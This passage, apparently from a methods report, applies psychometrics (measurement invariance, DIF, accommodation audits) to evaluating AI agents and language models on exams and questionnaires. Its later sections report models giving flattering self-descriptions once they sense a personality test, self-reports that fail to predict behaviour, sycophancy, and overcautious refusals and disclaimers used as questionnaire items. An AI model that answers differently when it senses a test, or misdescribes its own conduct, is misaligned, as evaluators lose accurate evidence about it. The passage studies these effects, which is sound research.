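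An older summary, LSAC's *Test Takers with Disabilities*, reports that 261 law students with nonstandard LSAT scores had considerably lower first-year grades than other students. A later LSAC study, quoted in *LSAC Reports on Accommodated Test-taking*, found that the LSAT scores of extra-time candidates tend to predict higher first-year grades than these students get. But their undergraduate grades also overpredict their first-year grades, and extra time on the LSAT cannot have inflated their undergraduate grades. Perhaps they also had extra time in college exams, or law school gave them less support.

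Henderson raises another possibility, that LSAT scores and law school exam grades both depend partly on how fast someone works. If so, students who had extra time on the LSAT but not on law school exams could earn lower grades than their LSAT scores predicted, even if the LSAT had measured their reasoning well.

The MCAT, the entrance exam for American medical schools, has larger follow-up data. Among applicants for 2011 to 2013, schools accepted 43.9% of those with extra-time scores and 44.5% of those with standard scores. Among students who entered between 2000 and 2004, 82.1% of the 449 with extra-time scores passed the first part of the medical licensing exam at the first attempt, compared with 94.0% of other students. Within four years, 67.2% of those with extra-time scores had graduated, compared with 86.1% of the others. These differences remained after adjustment for MCAT scores and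 undergraduate grades. The graduation gap shrank from about 19 percentage points at four years to 8 at eight years, so part of it came from slower progress.

Equal MCAT scores therefore did not predict equal results, and there are at least two possible explanations. Extra time may have raised some scores too far, or students may have faced a barrier in medical school that the extra time had removed from the test. Lovett describes the second as a general tension between access and generalisation, because a score obtained with help may not predict performance where that help is missing.

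### A procedure for agents

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent can do spreadsheet work for an office. The standard test shows the agent screenshots, and some agents have trouble finding things in them. The proposed change is to add a text list of the controls and cells on the screen.

1. **Fix the claim and the labels.** Finish the audit before looking at any scores. If the claim includes finding things on a screen, the text list is a modification and the remaining steps can't rescue it.
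2. **Inspect what the change supplies.** A list of every control in a fixed order leaves the agent to choose. A list that puts the right button first, or mentions only the cells the task needs, does some of the work. The same check applies to memory, such as the notes a harness carries from move to move in the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games.
3. **Test for the barrier directly.** Run the earlier button-clicking test on each system. The developer's description of a model as able to read images is no substitute for this, just as teachers' judgement was no substitute for testing the children.
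4. **Choose a comparison group.** It should consist of systems that pass the button test and still have room to improve on the spreadsheet tasks.
5. **Run both groups with and without the change.** Use the same tasks, clear the agent's memory between runs, repeat each task several times and report all four averages.
6. **Compare the scores with results elsewhere.** Real spreadsheet jobs from the office would do, as long as they were not part of the test.

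The fourth step is the hardest. The easiest comparison group to assemble is other models that read screenshots well, but these may also be better at spreadsheets, which brings back the ceiling problem. The tester can reduce it by first giving every model some spreadsheet problems in plain text and choosing models with similar scores. Testing several models is better than running one model many times. Starace's experiment on GAIA found that a change of scaffold can help some models much more than others, so even a precise result for one model may not hold for the others.

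A second approach is to use one model as both groups. The tester takes a model that reads the screen well and creates the barrier artificially, for example by blurring the screenshots. Both groups then have the same target skill because they are the same model. Suppose the model scores 72 with clear screenshots and 40 with blurred ones. If adding the text list raises the blurred score to about 72 and leaves the clear score unchanged, the list has probably done little more than remove the barrier. If both scores rise to 95, the list has made the tasks easier in some other way. However, blurring may not resemble the trouble that other agents have with screenshots.

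People can also serve as a comparison group, especially when a test already has human results. If people who can see the screen do much better with the list of controls, the list provides more than access. If they don't improve, that is weaker evidence that the list provides only access, because people may not bother to read a long list.

The results of the fifth step suggest what to do next:

| Systems facing the barrier | Comparison systems | Likely explanation | What to do |
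|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | No change, with room to improve | The barrier was lowering scores | Treat the change as an accommodation, subject to steps 2 and 6 |
| Gain more | Gain less | A barrier that affects everyone to some degree, or an easier target skill | Read the logs to see what the gains came from, then rely on step 6 |
| Gain | Gain about as much | A general burden, or an easier target skill | Make the change for every system or for none |
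| No change | No change | The supposed barrier did not matter, or the change failed to remove it | Check that the agents used the list; if they did, let the low scores stand |
| Any result | Fall | The change adds a barrier of its own | Redesign it |

At the last step, a tester can run an agent through the same jobs again with more support, whereas researchers could not send the MCAT students through medical school a second time. Suppose an agent does well on the test, where it has the text list, and badly in the office, where it doesn't. The tester can supply the list in the office and rerun the jobs. If the agent now does well, it did badly before because it lacked the list. If it still does badly, the test score was probably too high, or the office jobs need skills that the test left out.

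### Where the analogy stops

Schools make accommodations partly because they owe something to the student. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires reasonable accommodations to prevent discrimination, but not changes that fundamentally alter a test. A blind candidate can therefore insist on a usable version of an arithmetic test even if nobody else cares whether the score is accurate. Testers may owe no such duty to an AI agent. They usually change an agent's test to avoid drawing the wrong conclusion, and sometimes avoiding it requires leaving the barrier in place. For example, a company that wants an agent to operate an old booking system from screenshots should test it on screenshots. Developers competing for the company's business can still claim fair treatment, but they do so on their own behalf, not the agent's.

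Phillips's fourth question, whether the taker could adapt to the standard conditions, also works differently for agents. Lovett recommends treating a student's difficulty where possible before accommodating it, because greater independence is good for the student. An agent's developer may fix its trouble with screenshots in the next version, so a tester can reasonably report the failure and wait. A tester who does adopt the text list should repeat the button test for each new version, since the trouble may have been fixed.

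Comparing gains is less reliable for AI models than for children, though the arithmetic is the same. We can reasonably expect children who struggle to decode text to do mathematics in much the same way as other children once someone reads them the questions. But two AI models may work very differently even when both can read the screen, so they can reach the same average score while doing badly on quite different questions.

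## Testing whether scores mean the same thing in two groups

A test can measure different things in two groups even when their scores are equal. The formal condition for comparing scores across groups is called measurement invariance. Psychologists have developed several ways to check for it, mostly to compare groups of people, such as men and women or the populations of different countries.

The condition is:

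P(X | θ, G) = P(X | θ)

X is the score, either on one question (an *item*) or on the whole test. θ (theta) is the taker's level of the construct, which nobody can observe directly. G is the taker's group, and the vertical bar means "given". The left-hand side is the probability of each possible score for takers in one group at a particular level of the construct, and the right-hand side is the same probability for all takers at that level. If the two are always equal, then once we know how good someone is at arithmetic, knowing their group doesn't help us predict their score.

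*Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance* (Meredith, 1993) credits this definition to a 1989 paper by Gideon Mellenbergh and works out many of its consequences. The definition allows groups to have different average scores. *Different Kinds of DIF* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2002) distinguishes bias from *impact*, a difference in scores caused by a real difference in the construct. For example, if accountants outscore poets on an arithmetic test because they are better at arithmetic, the difference is impact, but if they outscore poets who are just as good at arithmetic, it is bias.

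### Four levels of invariance

Researchers often check invariance with a factor model, which splits each item score into parts:

x = τ + Λη + ε

Here x is the list of a taker's item scores, and η (eta) is the construct, called θ above. Λ (lambda) holds the *loadings*, the amounts by which each item score rises when the construct rises by one unit. τ (tau) holds the *intercepts*, the expected item scores of a taker whose construct level is zero on the chosen scale. ε (epsilon) is whatever else affects the item scores, such as luck or a skill that only one item needs.

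Suppose people and AI models answer an item scored from 0 to 10. The loading is 0.8 in both groups, and both groups have an average construct level of 5. The intercept is 3.0 for people and 2.5 for models, perhaps because the answer format lowers the models' scores by half a point. People then average 3.0 + 0.8 × 5 = 7.0, and models average 2.5 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.5. The observed gap is 0.5 points even though the groups have the same average level of the construct.

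Researchers usually test for invariance in stages, and each stage adds a requirement to the one before:

| Level | What has to be the same in both groups | What a tester can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | Only the general structure, not scores |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How much the construct varies within each group, and how it relates to other measures |
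| Scalar | Also the intercepts | The groups' average levels of the construct |
| Strict | Also the variance of ε for each item | Observed scores of individuals, including who passes a cut-off |

The example above meets the metric requirement but not the scalar one. If the loading were 0.8 for people and 0.4 for models, the example would fail the metric requirement too, because the same improvement in the construct would raise people's scores twice as much as models' scores.

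Strict invariance matters most for tests with a pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 70, and an equally skilled person and agent each have an expected score of 65. If the person's scores have a standard deviation of 5, the person passes about 16% of the time. If the agent's scores have a standard deviation of 10, it passes about 31% of the time. For this reason, Meredith argued that fair hiring and admissions require strict invariance.

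Tests can fail these checks even when the two groups are fairly similar. Meredith analysed twelve cognitive tests that 86 women and 71 men in long-running Berkeley studies took at about age 53. His model fitted satisfactorily only when he let some intercepts and residual variances differ between the sexes. One difference was on a test of general information, and he was almost certain it arose because the men had more education.

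The table also needs a qualification for benchmarks that mark each task only as right or wrong. *Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) shows that for such items, scalar invariance is not enough to justify comparing the groups' average levels of the construct.

### Checking one item at a time

An item shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) when test takers of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Testers cannot observe ability, so they usually match test takers on total score. The Mantel–Haenszel method, which the Educational Testing Service has long used, sorts test takers into strata by total score and compares the two groups within each stratum.

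Suppose 200 people and 200 models take a test, and half of each group falls into each of two strata. Their results on one item are:

| Stratum | People right | People wrong | Models right | Models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low total score | 40 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| High total score | 80 | 20 | 60 | 40 |

1. In each stratum, multiply the number of people who were right by the number of models that were wrong, and divide by the size of the stratum. This gives 40 × 80 / 200 = 16 for the low stratum and 80 × 40 / 200 = 16 for the high one, a total of 32.
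2. Do the same with the people who were wrong and the models that were right. This gives 60 × 20 / 200 = 6 and 20 × 60 / 200 = 6, a total of 12.
3. Divide the first total by the second. The common odds ratio is 32/12 = 2.67.

Among takers with similar totals, the odds of a correct answer (the number right divided by the number wrong) are 2.67 times as high for people as for models. ETS converts this ratio to its delta scale by taking −2.35 × ln(2.67), which is about −2.3. The minus sign means the item is harder for the models. ETS counts a delta as large if its absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. The 95% interval here runs from about −3.4 to −1.3, entirely below −1, so this is a large difference against the models.

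Two groups can have different raw success rates on an item without DIF. Suppose both groups had succeeded 40% of the time in the low stratum and 80% in the high one, but 150 of the 200 people and 50 of the 200 models were in the high stratum. Then 70% of people and 50% of models would have got the item right overall, but the odds ratio would be 1, so the whole gap would be impact.

The method can also miss a difference that changes direction between strata. In *Contingency Table Models for Assessing Item Bias*, Mellenbergh (1982) distinguished uniform bias, which goes the same way at every level of ability, from nonuniform bias. Suppose 60 of 100 models succeed in each stratum, while 40 of 100 people succeed in the low stratum and 80 of 100 in the high one. The models do better than people in the low stratum and worse in the high one, but the two totals are both 24, so the common odds ratio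 is exactly 1 and the delta is zero. Each stratum is therefore worth examining before the strata are combined.

### What DIF cannot show

A large delta doesn't explain why the item differs. Borsboom and colleagues give the example of a height questionnaire with the item "I would do well on a basketball team". A tall woman imagines a women's team and agrees, while a man of the same height imagines a men's team and disagrees. The item has DIF, but it still contains information about height, because both people are judging their height relative to their own sex. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that removing such an item can make a test worse, and that it is better to model the comparison people are making.

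A similar problem could easily arise when a model responds to "I work faster than most", because it may be impossible to tell whether "most" means most people or most models.

Other causes of DIF are errors in the test. The earlier GSM8K question, where the grader rejected "$7.00", would show DIF against models that habitually write the cents. Truong and colleagues report that about 8.8% of the items in that benchmark had errors of some kind. When researchers removed the items flagged by their statistical checks, DeepSeek-R1 rose from ninth to second among eleven models. The statistics can identify a suspect item, but someone has to read it to find out what went wrong.

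DIF analysis also can't reveal a bias that all the items share. Suppose blurred screenshots make every task in a test harder for an agent by about the same amount. The agent's total falls along with its item scores, so the method compares it with less able people who have similarly low totals. No item stands out, so the test appears free of DIF.

A factor model has the same limitation. If every item has a loading of 0.8 and every intercept is 0.5 lower for the AI models, the data look the same as if the AI models' construct level were 0.625 lower. Van de Vijver's *Towards a Theory of Bias and Equivalence* uses the term "method bias" for a problem that affects the whole instrument, and distinguishes it from item bias. To find method bias, a tester needs evidence beyond the item scores, such as the button-clicking test or an experiment that removes the suspected barrier.

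### How much invariance a comparison needs

Methodologists disagree about how much of this is necessary. Wu, Li and Zumbo, in an article on comparing countries, treat strict invariance as necessary for comparing a construct across groups. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) sets a somewhat lower bar for comparing the scores of people and language models. It requires scalar invariance, or threshold invariance for answers on an ordered scale such as "disagree" to "agree". A threshold is the point on the underlying construct at which test takers move from one answer to the next.

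Real data often fail such tests, and a common compromise is *partial invariance*. Researchers let the loadings or intercepts of a few items differ between the groups and use the remaining items to compare the groups. This works if the remaining items are equivalent, which researchers can't always establish from the data.

Suppose people and models average the same score on seven of ten tasks, but the models average one point lower on the other three. If the researcher frees those three tasks, the comparison shows no difference between the groups. If all ten tasks count, the models average 0.3 points lower. Both analyses can fit the same data, and the choice between them depends on what the test is for. If the three tasks involve reading charts, and the audit classed chart reading as a target skill, the models really are worse at what the test measures. If the audit classed it as only an access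 skill, it makes sense to leave the three tasks out of the comparison.

Some psychometricians conclude from this ambiguity that groups can be compared without invariance. In their view, an average difference can be meaningful even when the difference varies from item to item, just as a drug's average effect can be meaningful when it helps some patients more than others. They also warn that with three or more groups, partial invariance can mean comparing each pair on a different set of items. These are good reasons not to delete items automatically, but test designers still need to justify their choice of items, because the average depends on how many chart tasks they include.

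Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*, make a different objection, based on international surveys of values. They argue that much apparent non-invariance comes from the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends. If a country averages 9.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, most answers are 9 or 10, so answers to different items have much less room to vary together than in a country that averages 5.5. The statistical relations between items can therefore differ even if people in both countries understand the questions in the same way. Welzel and colleagues also report that non-invariance did not affect how the constructs related to other variables of interest.

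Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that several of these arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. The two sides disagree partly about what a score represents. In a *reflective* model, the construct produces the answers, as anxiety might produce both sweating and worry, so the items should correlate. In a *formative* model, the items make up the construct, as income and education make up social status, and they need not correlate. Meuleman and colleagues object that Welzel and colleagues treat values as formative without enough theoretical argument, and without discussing how much harder this makes it to validate a questionnaire. Welzel and colleagues maintain in a rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, that non-invariance is an artefact of differing group averages, and offer a mathematical proof and an empirical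 illustration.

The point about fixed ends probably applies to many AI benchmarks, where models often score close to 0% or 100%. A tester who finds non-invariance on such a benchmark should first check whether one group's scores are bunched near either limit. If they are, that may explain the non-invariance, but it also makes the scores poor evidence of how far apart the groups are.

In *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, Bratt considers invariance valuable but not strictly necessary for every comparison. Using European Social Survey data from 546,954 respondents in 39 countries, he found that country-level trust scores were practically the same whether he took simple averages of the questions or used a factor model. This suggests that the scoring method mattered little in that survey. It is weaker evidence that the answers meant the same thing in every country, because both methods use the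 same answers.

For agents, the distinction between reflective and formative scores may matter more than the statistical dispute. Suppose a company takes 50 jobs from its own office and counts how many an agent completes. The count summarizes performance on those jobs, and the company can compare it with an employee's count without assuming that one underlying ability produced both. It still has to show that the 50 jobs are a fair sample of its work. But if the company infers that the agent has as much "office ability" as the employee, and will therefore do as well on other work, it needs evidence that the score reflects the same ability in both.

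### When one group consists of AI systems

Meredith's definition applies to subgroups of a parent population for which the test is appropriate. Men and women, for example, are subgroups of people. It is not clear what population would contain both people and language models, or whether anyone could draw a random sample from it.

Even a population made up only of models is hard to define. In the 2026 version of their paper, Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers haven't agreed on what counts as one test taker. Some treat each model as an individual. Others treat one model as a population, whose members are either its repeated answers or the different characters it is instructed to play. Sühr and colleagues think the right choice may depend on the purpose, but that researchers should justify their choice rather than make it ad hoc.

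Counting models doesn't solve the problem either. A public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, listed about 4,500 models, but many were versions of a few base models. This is a bit like surveying 4,500 people from a handful of families. Even base models from different developers may not be fully independent, because they may have learned from much of the same text.

At the same time, as Truong and colleagues note, models differ from one another far more than human examinees usually do. Differences in architecture, training data or training methods may make an item harder for one family of models than for another of equal overall ability. A sample can therefore contain many near-copies and still leave out most of the variety. Invariance between two families of models also doesn't guarantee invariance for a third. Meredith made the same point about people, noting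 that a test that is invariant between the sexes may not be invariant once the researcher also divides people by age.

Training can also change what a score means. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Training that improves a model's accuracy on law could therefore raise its overall score nearly six times as much as training that improves its accuracy on chemistry by the same amount. Sühr and colleagues argue that calling such a gain an increase in general intelligence would be absurd. So invariance can fail between two models, or between two versions of one model, even when the comparison includes no people.

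If only some test questions have leaked into the training data, they may show DIF in the models' favour. If the whole test has leaked, the models' total scores rise too, so a DIF analysis may find nothing unusual.

Large samples of models exist. Truong and colleagues cite Ilić and Gignac's factor analysis of 591 language models, in which one general factor accounted for 66% of the variance across benchmarks. This factor resembles the general factor in human intelligence tests, but it may have a different cause. Sühr and colleagues suggest that correlations between benchmarks may largely reflect model size and the amount of training data. Truong and colleagues note that work of this kind has not yet used differential item functioning (DIF) analysis, among other tools.

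When few models are available, researchers can enlarge the sample by running one model many times. Sühr and colleagues did this to follow earlier work, in an example that used 100 runs of GPT-4 on a personality questionnaire, but they acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable. They had to leave out 18 items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied between runs. For an item about being inventive, the loading on open-mindedness was 0.25 for GPT-4, compared with 0.60 in a sample of 470 people.

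The deeper problem is that differences between the 100 runs come from randomness in how one model generates text. Differences between 100 people come mostly from the people. Lin calls the mistake of treating repeated answers as independent test takers *pseudoreplication*. A thousand runs of ten models give a better estimate of how those ten models behave, but they are still ten models. (How much information correlated runs add is a question for the section on time limits and isolation.)

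### What ten models can support

Suppose a tester has results from 200 people and ten models, with five models in each stratum. If one of the five models in the low stratum and three of the five in the high stratum answer the item correctly, the proportions are the same as before, and the Mantel–Haenszel delta is still −2.3. But with so few models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −5.7 to +1, so the item could be extremely unfair to models or slightly easier for them. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the interval assumes that the ten models are independent.

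The tester can't fit a factor model to the group either. With twelve items, even a simple version has twelve loadings, twelve intercepts and twelve residual variances, and ten models are too few to estimate them separately. The tester therefore can't meet Lin's condition for comparing the average construct levels of people and models. Correlations with outside performance are slightly more practical, but with ten independent models a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Lin also advises against relying on conventional cluster-robust standard errors, a common correction for repeated observations, when there are few clusters.

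Checks on individual models are more useful. The 200 people are enough to estimate roughly how hard each item is for people, so the tester can compare one model's pattern of answers with theirs. Suppose people who get 50 of 100 items right typically solve 42 of the easier half and 8 of the harder half. If a model also gets 50 right but solves 25 from each half, its score doesn't mean what the same score means for a person. This check needs many items but only one model. A humanlike pattern doesn't prove that the model uses the same skills as people, and the check is little use for a model that gets nearly everything right or wrong.

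The tester can also list the items that most people solve and most of the models fail, or vice versa, and read the logs for each. With ten models, this can identify items to investigate, but it isn't a significance test. Grouping related models first helps, because if eight models fail an item and six of them share a base model, the result is closer to three independent failures than to eight.

Experiments are the best way to find out why an item works differently in two groups. Researchers can change one feature of an item and give it again to the same model, with the model keeping no memory of the first attempt. They can't do this with people. Sühr and colleagues mention changing the order of the answer options, and giving several models the same extra training so that they start with similar knowledge. If a model fails a chart item but solves it when the same numbers appear in a table,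 it probably had trouble reading the chart. The tester needs to repeat both versions several times and try other chart items before drawing a conclusion about that model. A conclusion about models in general would need more models, from more than a few families.

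## Human exams and questionnaires given to language models

Researchers have begun to run these checks on tests already given to language models. Exams and questionnaires raise different problems. An exam question has a right answer, whereas a questionnaire item such as "I am talkative" is useful only if the answer is true of the respondent.

### Exam questions that separate people from chatbots

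*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) appears to be the first DIF analysis of chatbots' exam answers. It compares chatbots with 931 students on a 22-question high school chemistry test, and with more than 4,800 candidates on 40 questions from the quantitative section of a university entrance exam. The chatbots were an older and a newer model from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, such as GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. The researchers gave each model the test as a PDF file and asked for a list of final answers. They repeated this 20 times in separate sessions, for a total of 120 runs.

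For each question, the researchers matched people and chatbots on their scores on all the other questions, then looked for differences using the Mantel–Haenszel method and logistic regression. Logistic regression can also detect a difference that changes direction between weak and strong test takers. Mantel–Haenszel flagged 17 of the chemistry questions and 29 of the entrance exam questions, while regression flagged 10 on each test.

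Mantel–Haenszel also flagged all 20 of the questions that the regression flagged, but always in the opposite direction. Such a complete reversal looks more like a swapped label than a disagreement between the methods, which is how Zeinfeld and colleagues treat it. On chemistry question 7, for example, 97% of students and 67% of chatbot runs were right, yet the Mantel–Haenszel results list the question as favoring the chatbots. The regression results for chemistry all agree with the raw scores.

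To see how often the methods raise false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random samples of people 50 times. Regression flagged nothing on the entrance exam. Its false alarms on the chemistry test came mostly from three questions that barely correlated with the rest of the test, so the researchers recommend ignoring questions whose correlation is below 0.20. Mantel–Haenszel raised scattered false alarms on both tests. However, each sample of people contained separate individuals, while the 120 chatbot runs came from only six models, so this check can't measure how often the quirks of one or two models would make a question look hard for chatbots in general.

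On the chemistry test, students averaged about 71% and chatbots about 76%, but the differences on single questions were much larger. Two chemistry experts proposed explanations for eight of them:

| Question | Students right | Chatbot runs right | Experts' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 56% | 87% | Chatbots avoided the common mistake of thinking that salt consists of atoms |
| 16 | 43% | 92% | They kept track of amounts and concentrations through several steps |
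| 17 | 48% | 98% | They applied conservation of matter to the whole experiment |
| 19 | 37% | 80% | They assigned oxidation states by rule |
| 6 and 7 | 92% and 97% | 48% and 67% | Chatbots misread incomplete diagrams and symbolic labels |
| 14 | 83% | 46% | They missed a subtlety of wording or slipped in a long calculation |
| 15 | 78% | 37% | They missed an implied condition or carried over an earlier error |

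These explanations are best read as hypotheses, because the experts already knew which group each question favoured and did not look at unflagged questions for comparison. The chatbots did well on question 16, which also takes several steps, so the number of steps can't fully explain the problem with question 14. Asking for only a list of final answers may also have mattered, since students can usually work things out on paper first.

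A researcher could rerun the test with written working allowed and the diagrams described in words, to see whether either change raises the chatbots' chemistry score. Trouble with diagrams makes that score too low only if the syllabus doesn't count reading them as chemistry.

### Scales for sexism, racism and morality

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models three questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism, racism and moral values in people. They treated each model as one test taker and gave it each item in a separate prompt, with five runs.

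When the researchers reworded the items, most models were about as consistent as a sample of 144 people. Replacing the colon after "Your answer" with a question mark usually left at least three quarters of the answers unchanged. Reversing the order of the answer options changed more answers. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism scale. Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, changed every answer on the racism scale, as it would if it always picked the option listed first. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro kept only 62% of its answers on the morality questionnaire.

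The three tests related to one another roughly as they do in people. Sexism correlated 0.47 with racism, respect for authority correlated 0.43 with benevolent sexism (the view that women are pure and need men's protection), and concern for fairness correlated −0.37 with hostile sexism. With 17 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so any one of these could be due to chance. All three did go in the predicted direction, which is somewhat encouraging.

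The researchers then compared the questionnaire scores with the models' behaviour. For sexism, each model wrote reference letters for 24 women and 24 men, and the researchers counted stereotyped words. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods in ten US cities to users who differed only in their stated race. For morality, the models gave advice on dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice supported the value being tested. The questionnaire scores correlated weakly or negatively with behaviour. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models that showed more bias in the practical task tended to get less biased questionnaire scores.

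The racism result was clearest when Jung and colleagues compared models of different sizes. On an index of income, rent, unemployment and similar measures, the gap between the neighbourhoods recommended to white and Black users was 0.86 for the 7B version of Qwen 2.5 and 3.21 for the 72B version. Larger models in a family tended to have bigger gaps but lower racism scores on the questionnaire. Size alone might explain this. A model can steer people between richer and poorer neighbourhoods only if it has learned which are which, and larger models have probably learned more both about neighbourhoods and about which answers people find acceptable. But the questionnaire would still mislead anyone who used it to choose a model for a housing website.

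The sexism result is less certain because the measure of behaviour is also flawed. The published list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so a letter about a woman contains more of these words than the same letter about a man. This raises the models' sexism scores on the letters and could also change how the models rank.

Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions about women or race trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. They also suspect that the fixed answer options are part of the problem, since people mostly use these models for open-ended writing.

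### Answers that make the model look good

People often adjust their answers to make a good impression, which psychologists call *socially desirable responding*. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Display Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, reported the same pattern in language models. They gave models varying numbers of questions on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). When a model had enough questions to infer that it was taking a personality test, its answers moved towards the desirable end of each trait. The team's project page, *LLMs Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gives higher extraversion and lower neuroticism as examples.

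This design is persuasive because the same model answers differently when only the number of questions changes. A flattering score alone is weaker evidence. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 4.69 out of 5 for conscientiousness, compared with 3.55 in a human sample, and 2.11 for neuroticism, compared with 3.04. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had similarly favourable scores on both traits, so the pattern spans several generations of models. But the conscientiousness score may be accurate, since GPT-5 may work more carefully than most people.

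Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, avoided this problem by giving nine models invented characters with known personality profiles. On ordinary agree–disagree scales, the models' answers were consistently more flattering than the profiles. When the models had to choose between two equally desirable statements, much of this distortion disappeared and their answers still mostly reflected the intended profiles. The second format is a real improvement, but playing an assigned character on a questionnaire is different from behaving like that character elsewhere.

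### A questionnaire written for language models

One possible reason for the gap between answers and behaviour is that human questionnaires cover the wrong things. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. He gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. The answers formed five factors, which he called responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The questionnaire was excellent by the usual internal standards, with reliability of at least 0.93 on every factor and the same factors in both halves of the data.

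To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests and collected five replies to each from every model. He asked 151 people to rate a sample of 300 replies and used three language models to rate all 2,500. The human and AI ratings of the models correlated 0.51 on average. The tested models' self-reports correlated only 0.09 with the human ratings, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

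Guardedness is the most informative case because human ratings were most reliable for that trait. Claude Opus 4.6's answers described a model about two standard deviations less guarded than average, but people rated its replies as slightly more guarded than average. Across all 25 models, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings was −0.14. The correlation for verbosity was higher, at 0.40, but even its interval included zero. Self-reported verbosity was also a poor predictor of how many words a model wrote.

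With 25 models, some of them related, the study can't rule out a moderate link for any single factor, but it makes a moderate average link unlikely, at least for these 20 requests. The format of the questions may also explain part of the gap. The questionnaire had agree–disagree statements and short scenarios with a choice of actions, and the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders even when they covered the same behaviour.

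On responsiveness, self-reports correlated 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. A developer who checked self-reports only against AI judges would have thought the questionnaire worked. Contreras treats the difference as suggestive, since it was only just significant and he did not correct for comparing several factors.

### When self-reports do predict behaviour

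Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found a stronger link between self-report and behaviour by asking narrower questions. They asked a model whether it intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, rather than whether it was cautious, and then had it play. They ran similar tests for honesty about confidence and for sycophancy (giving in to other people's opinions). They ran 11 models under many combinations of settings and checked whether self-report and behaviour rose and fell together within each model.

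When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation between answers and behavior averaged 0.40 across these three tasks, about as high as for people's stated intentions. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing. But a model may act consistently within a conversation only because its earlier answers are still in its context. With the task in a new conversation, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty, but from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy. Overall, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation.

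In a fourth task, which measured implicit bias, the correlation was negative in both arrangements. Models that stated a stronger intention to categorise people without bias tended to make more stereotyped choices.

Contreras compared models with one another rather than one model under different settings, so both results could hold. A model's answers about a specific behaviour may sometimes show how that behaviour varies with its instructions, even if the same answers are no use for ranking models. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend separate conversations for any self-report meant to predict behaviour after deployment, since a deployed model will rarely have its questionnaire answers in its context.

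### Whether to stop using human tests

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests. The makers of a psychological test define a trait, write items for a particular population, try them on a sample of that population, and keep revising until the answers fit the theory. This work gives the scores their meaning. Researchers who give the finished test to a language model skip this work, even though the model is outside the population and may not have the trait at all.

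They also object that in many studies, almost no result could count against the claim that a model has a humanlike trait. If a model's average personality score is close to the human average, researchers can call this evidence of a humanlike personality, and if it isn't, they can say the model has a different personality. A better study would predict a result that would be surprising if the claim were false.

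In the appendix's example of 100 GPT-4 runs, the item about being inventive was linked barely more strongly to open-mindedness than to neuroticism. This is good evidence against scoring repeated runs of GPT-4 as if they were a group of people. It is weaker evidence on whether the item could distinguish GPT-4 from other models.

A test can be useful without measuring a human trait. Cronbach and Meehl's hypothetical test X could predict sweaty palms before anyone knew whether it measured anxiety. Similarly, a law exam might help a firm choose a model for legal research even if nothing in the model resembles a lawyer's understanding.

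Sühr and colleagues agree that benchmarks can rank models, and cite work by Recht and colleagues, who built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks. The models' accuracy changed considerably on the new sets, but their order stayed much the same. But Sühr and colleagues say such rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, which rules out comparisons with people and probably many comparisons between commercial models.

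The reply is right in principle, but it needs evidence from models. A bar exam can be informative about a human lawyer partly because people who pass it have usually spent years learning things it doesn't test, such as checking that a case exists before citing it. A model can pass without that background. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases that an AI had generated. This shows that passing the exam doesn't guarantee the other skills, though exam scores might still predict something about models. A firm could test whether they do by giving a range of models both the exam and some of its own research tasks. If the exam scores predicted the task results, the firm could use the exam as a first filter, but it would have to check again once developers had trained newer models on similar questions.

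New tests designed for AI may also fail to measure what they should. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) propose profiling AI systems on properties such as calibration (whether confidence matches accuracy) and resistance to suggestion. These sound more useful than extraversion, but Contreras's questionnaire also covered relevant properties and had a tidy structure, and it still failed to predict behaviour. Sühr and colleagues call for validation as well as new content, and validation is harder.

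### Three conclusions from one score

Most of these disputes become easier once it is clear what someone wants to conclude from the score. Lin similarly matches the evidence a study needs to the ambition of its claim. For exams and questionnaires, three conclusions are worth keeping apart:

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs | Evidence that is not enough |
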